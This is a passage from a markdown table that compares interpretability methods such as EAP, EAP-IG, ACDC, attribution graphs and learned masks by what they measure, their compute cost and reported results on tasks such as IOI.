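| UNPACK | Signed credit for nodes, edges and paths | One forward pass and a backward calculation | No, but a control helps | No | Recovered the IOI connections tested |
| EAP | Estimated effect of an edge | Two forward passes, one backward | Yes | No | CMD 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | The same, with gradients averaged between inputs | About five times EAP | Yes | No | CMD 0.07 and the highest average CPR |
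| Second-order correction | Estimated total effect of a node | Two backward passes per node and step | Yes | No | Five steps cut the error in Llama 3.1 8B by 82 percent on IOI, 8 percent on facts |
| Path contribution | Share of the output difference for each path | One backward pass per step, plus a search | Yes | No | Exact search works on small networks, with no run on a language model yet |
| Attribution graph | Direct effects between learned features | About one backward pass per active feature | No | Yes | Correlation of 0.72 between influence and measured effects on other features |
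| ACDC | Change in output when an edge leaves the circuit | At least one run per edge | Yes | No | Recovered 79 to 99 percent of accuracy on a copying task in four Pythia models |
| Learned masks | A set of edges that preserves the output | An optimisation for each task | Yes | Yes | UGS had a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in two small models, 0.20 on MCQA in one |
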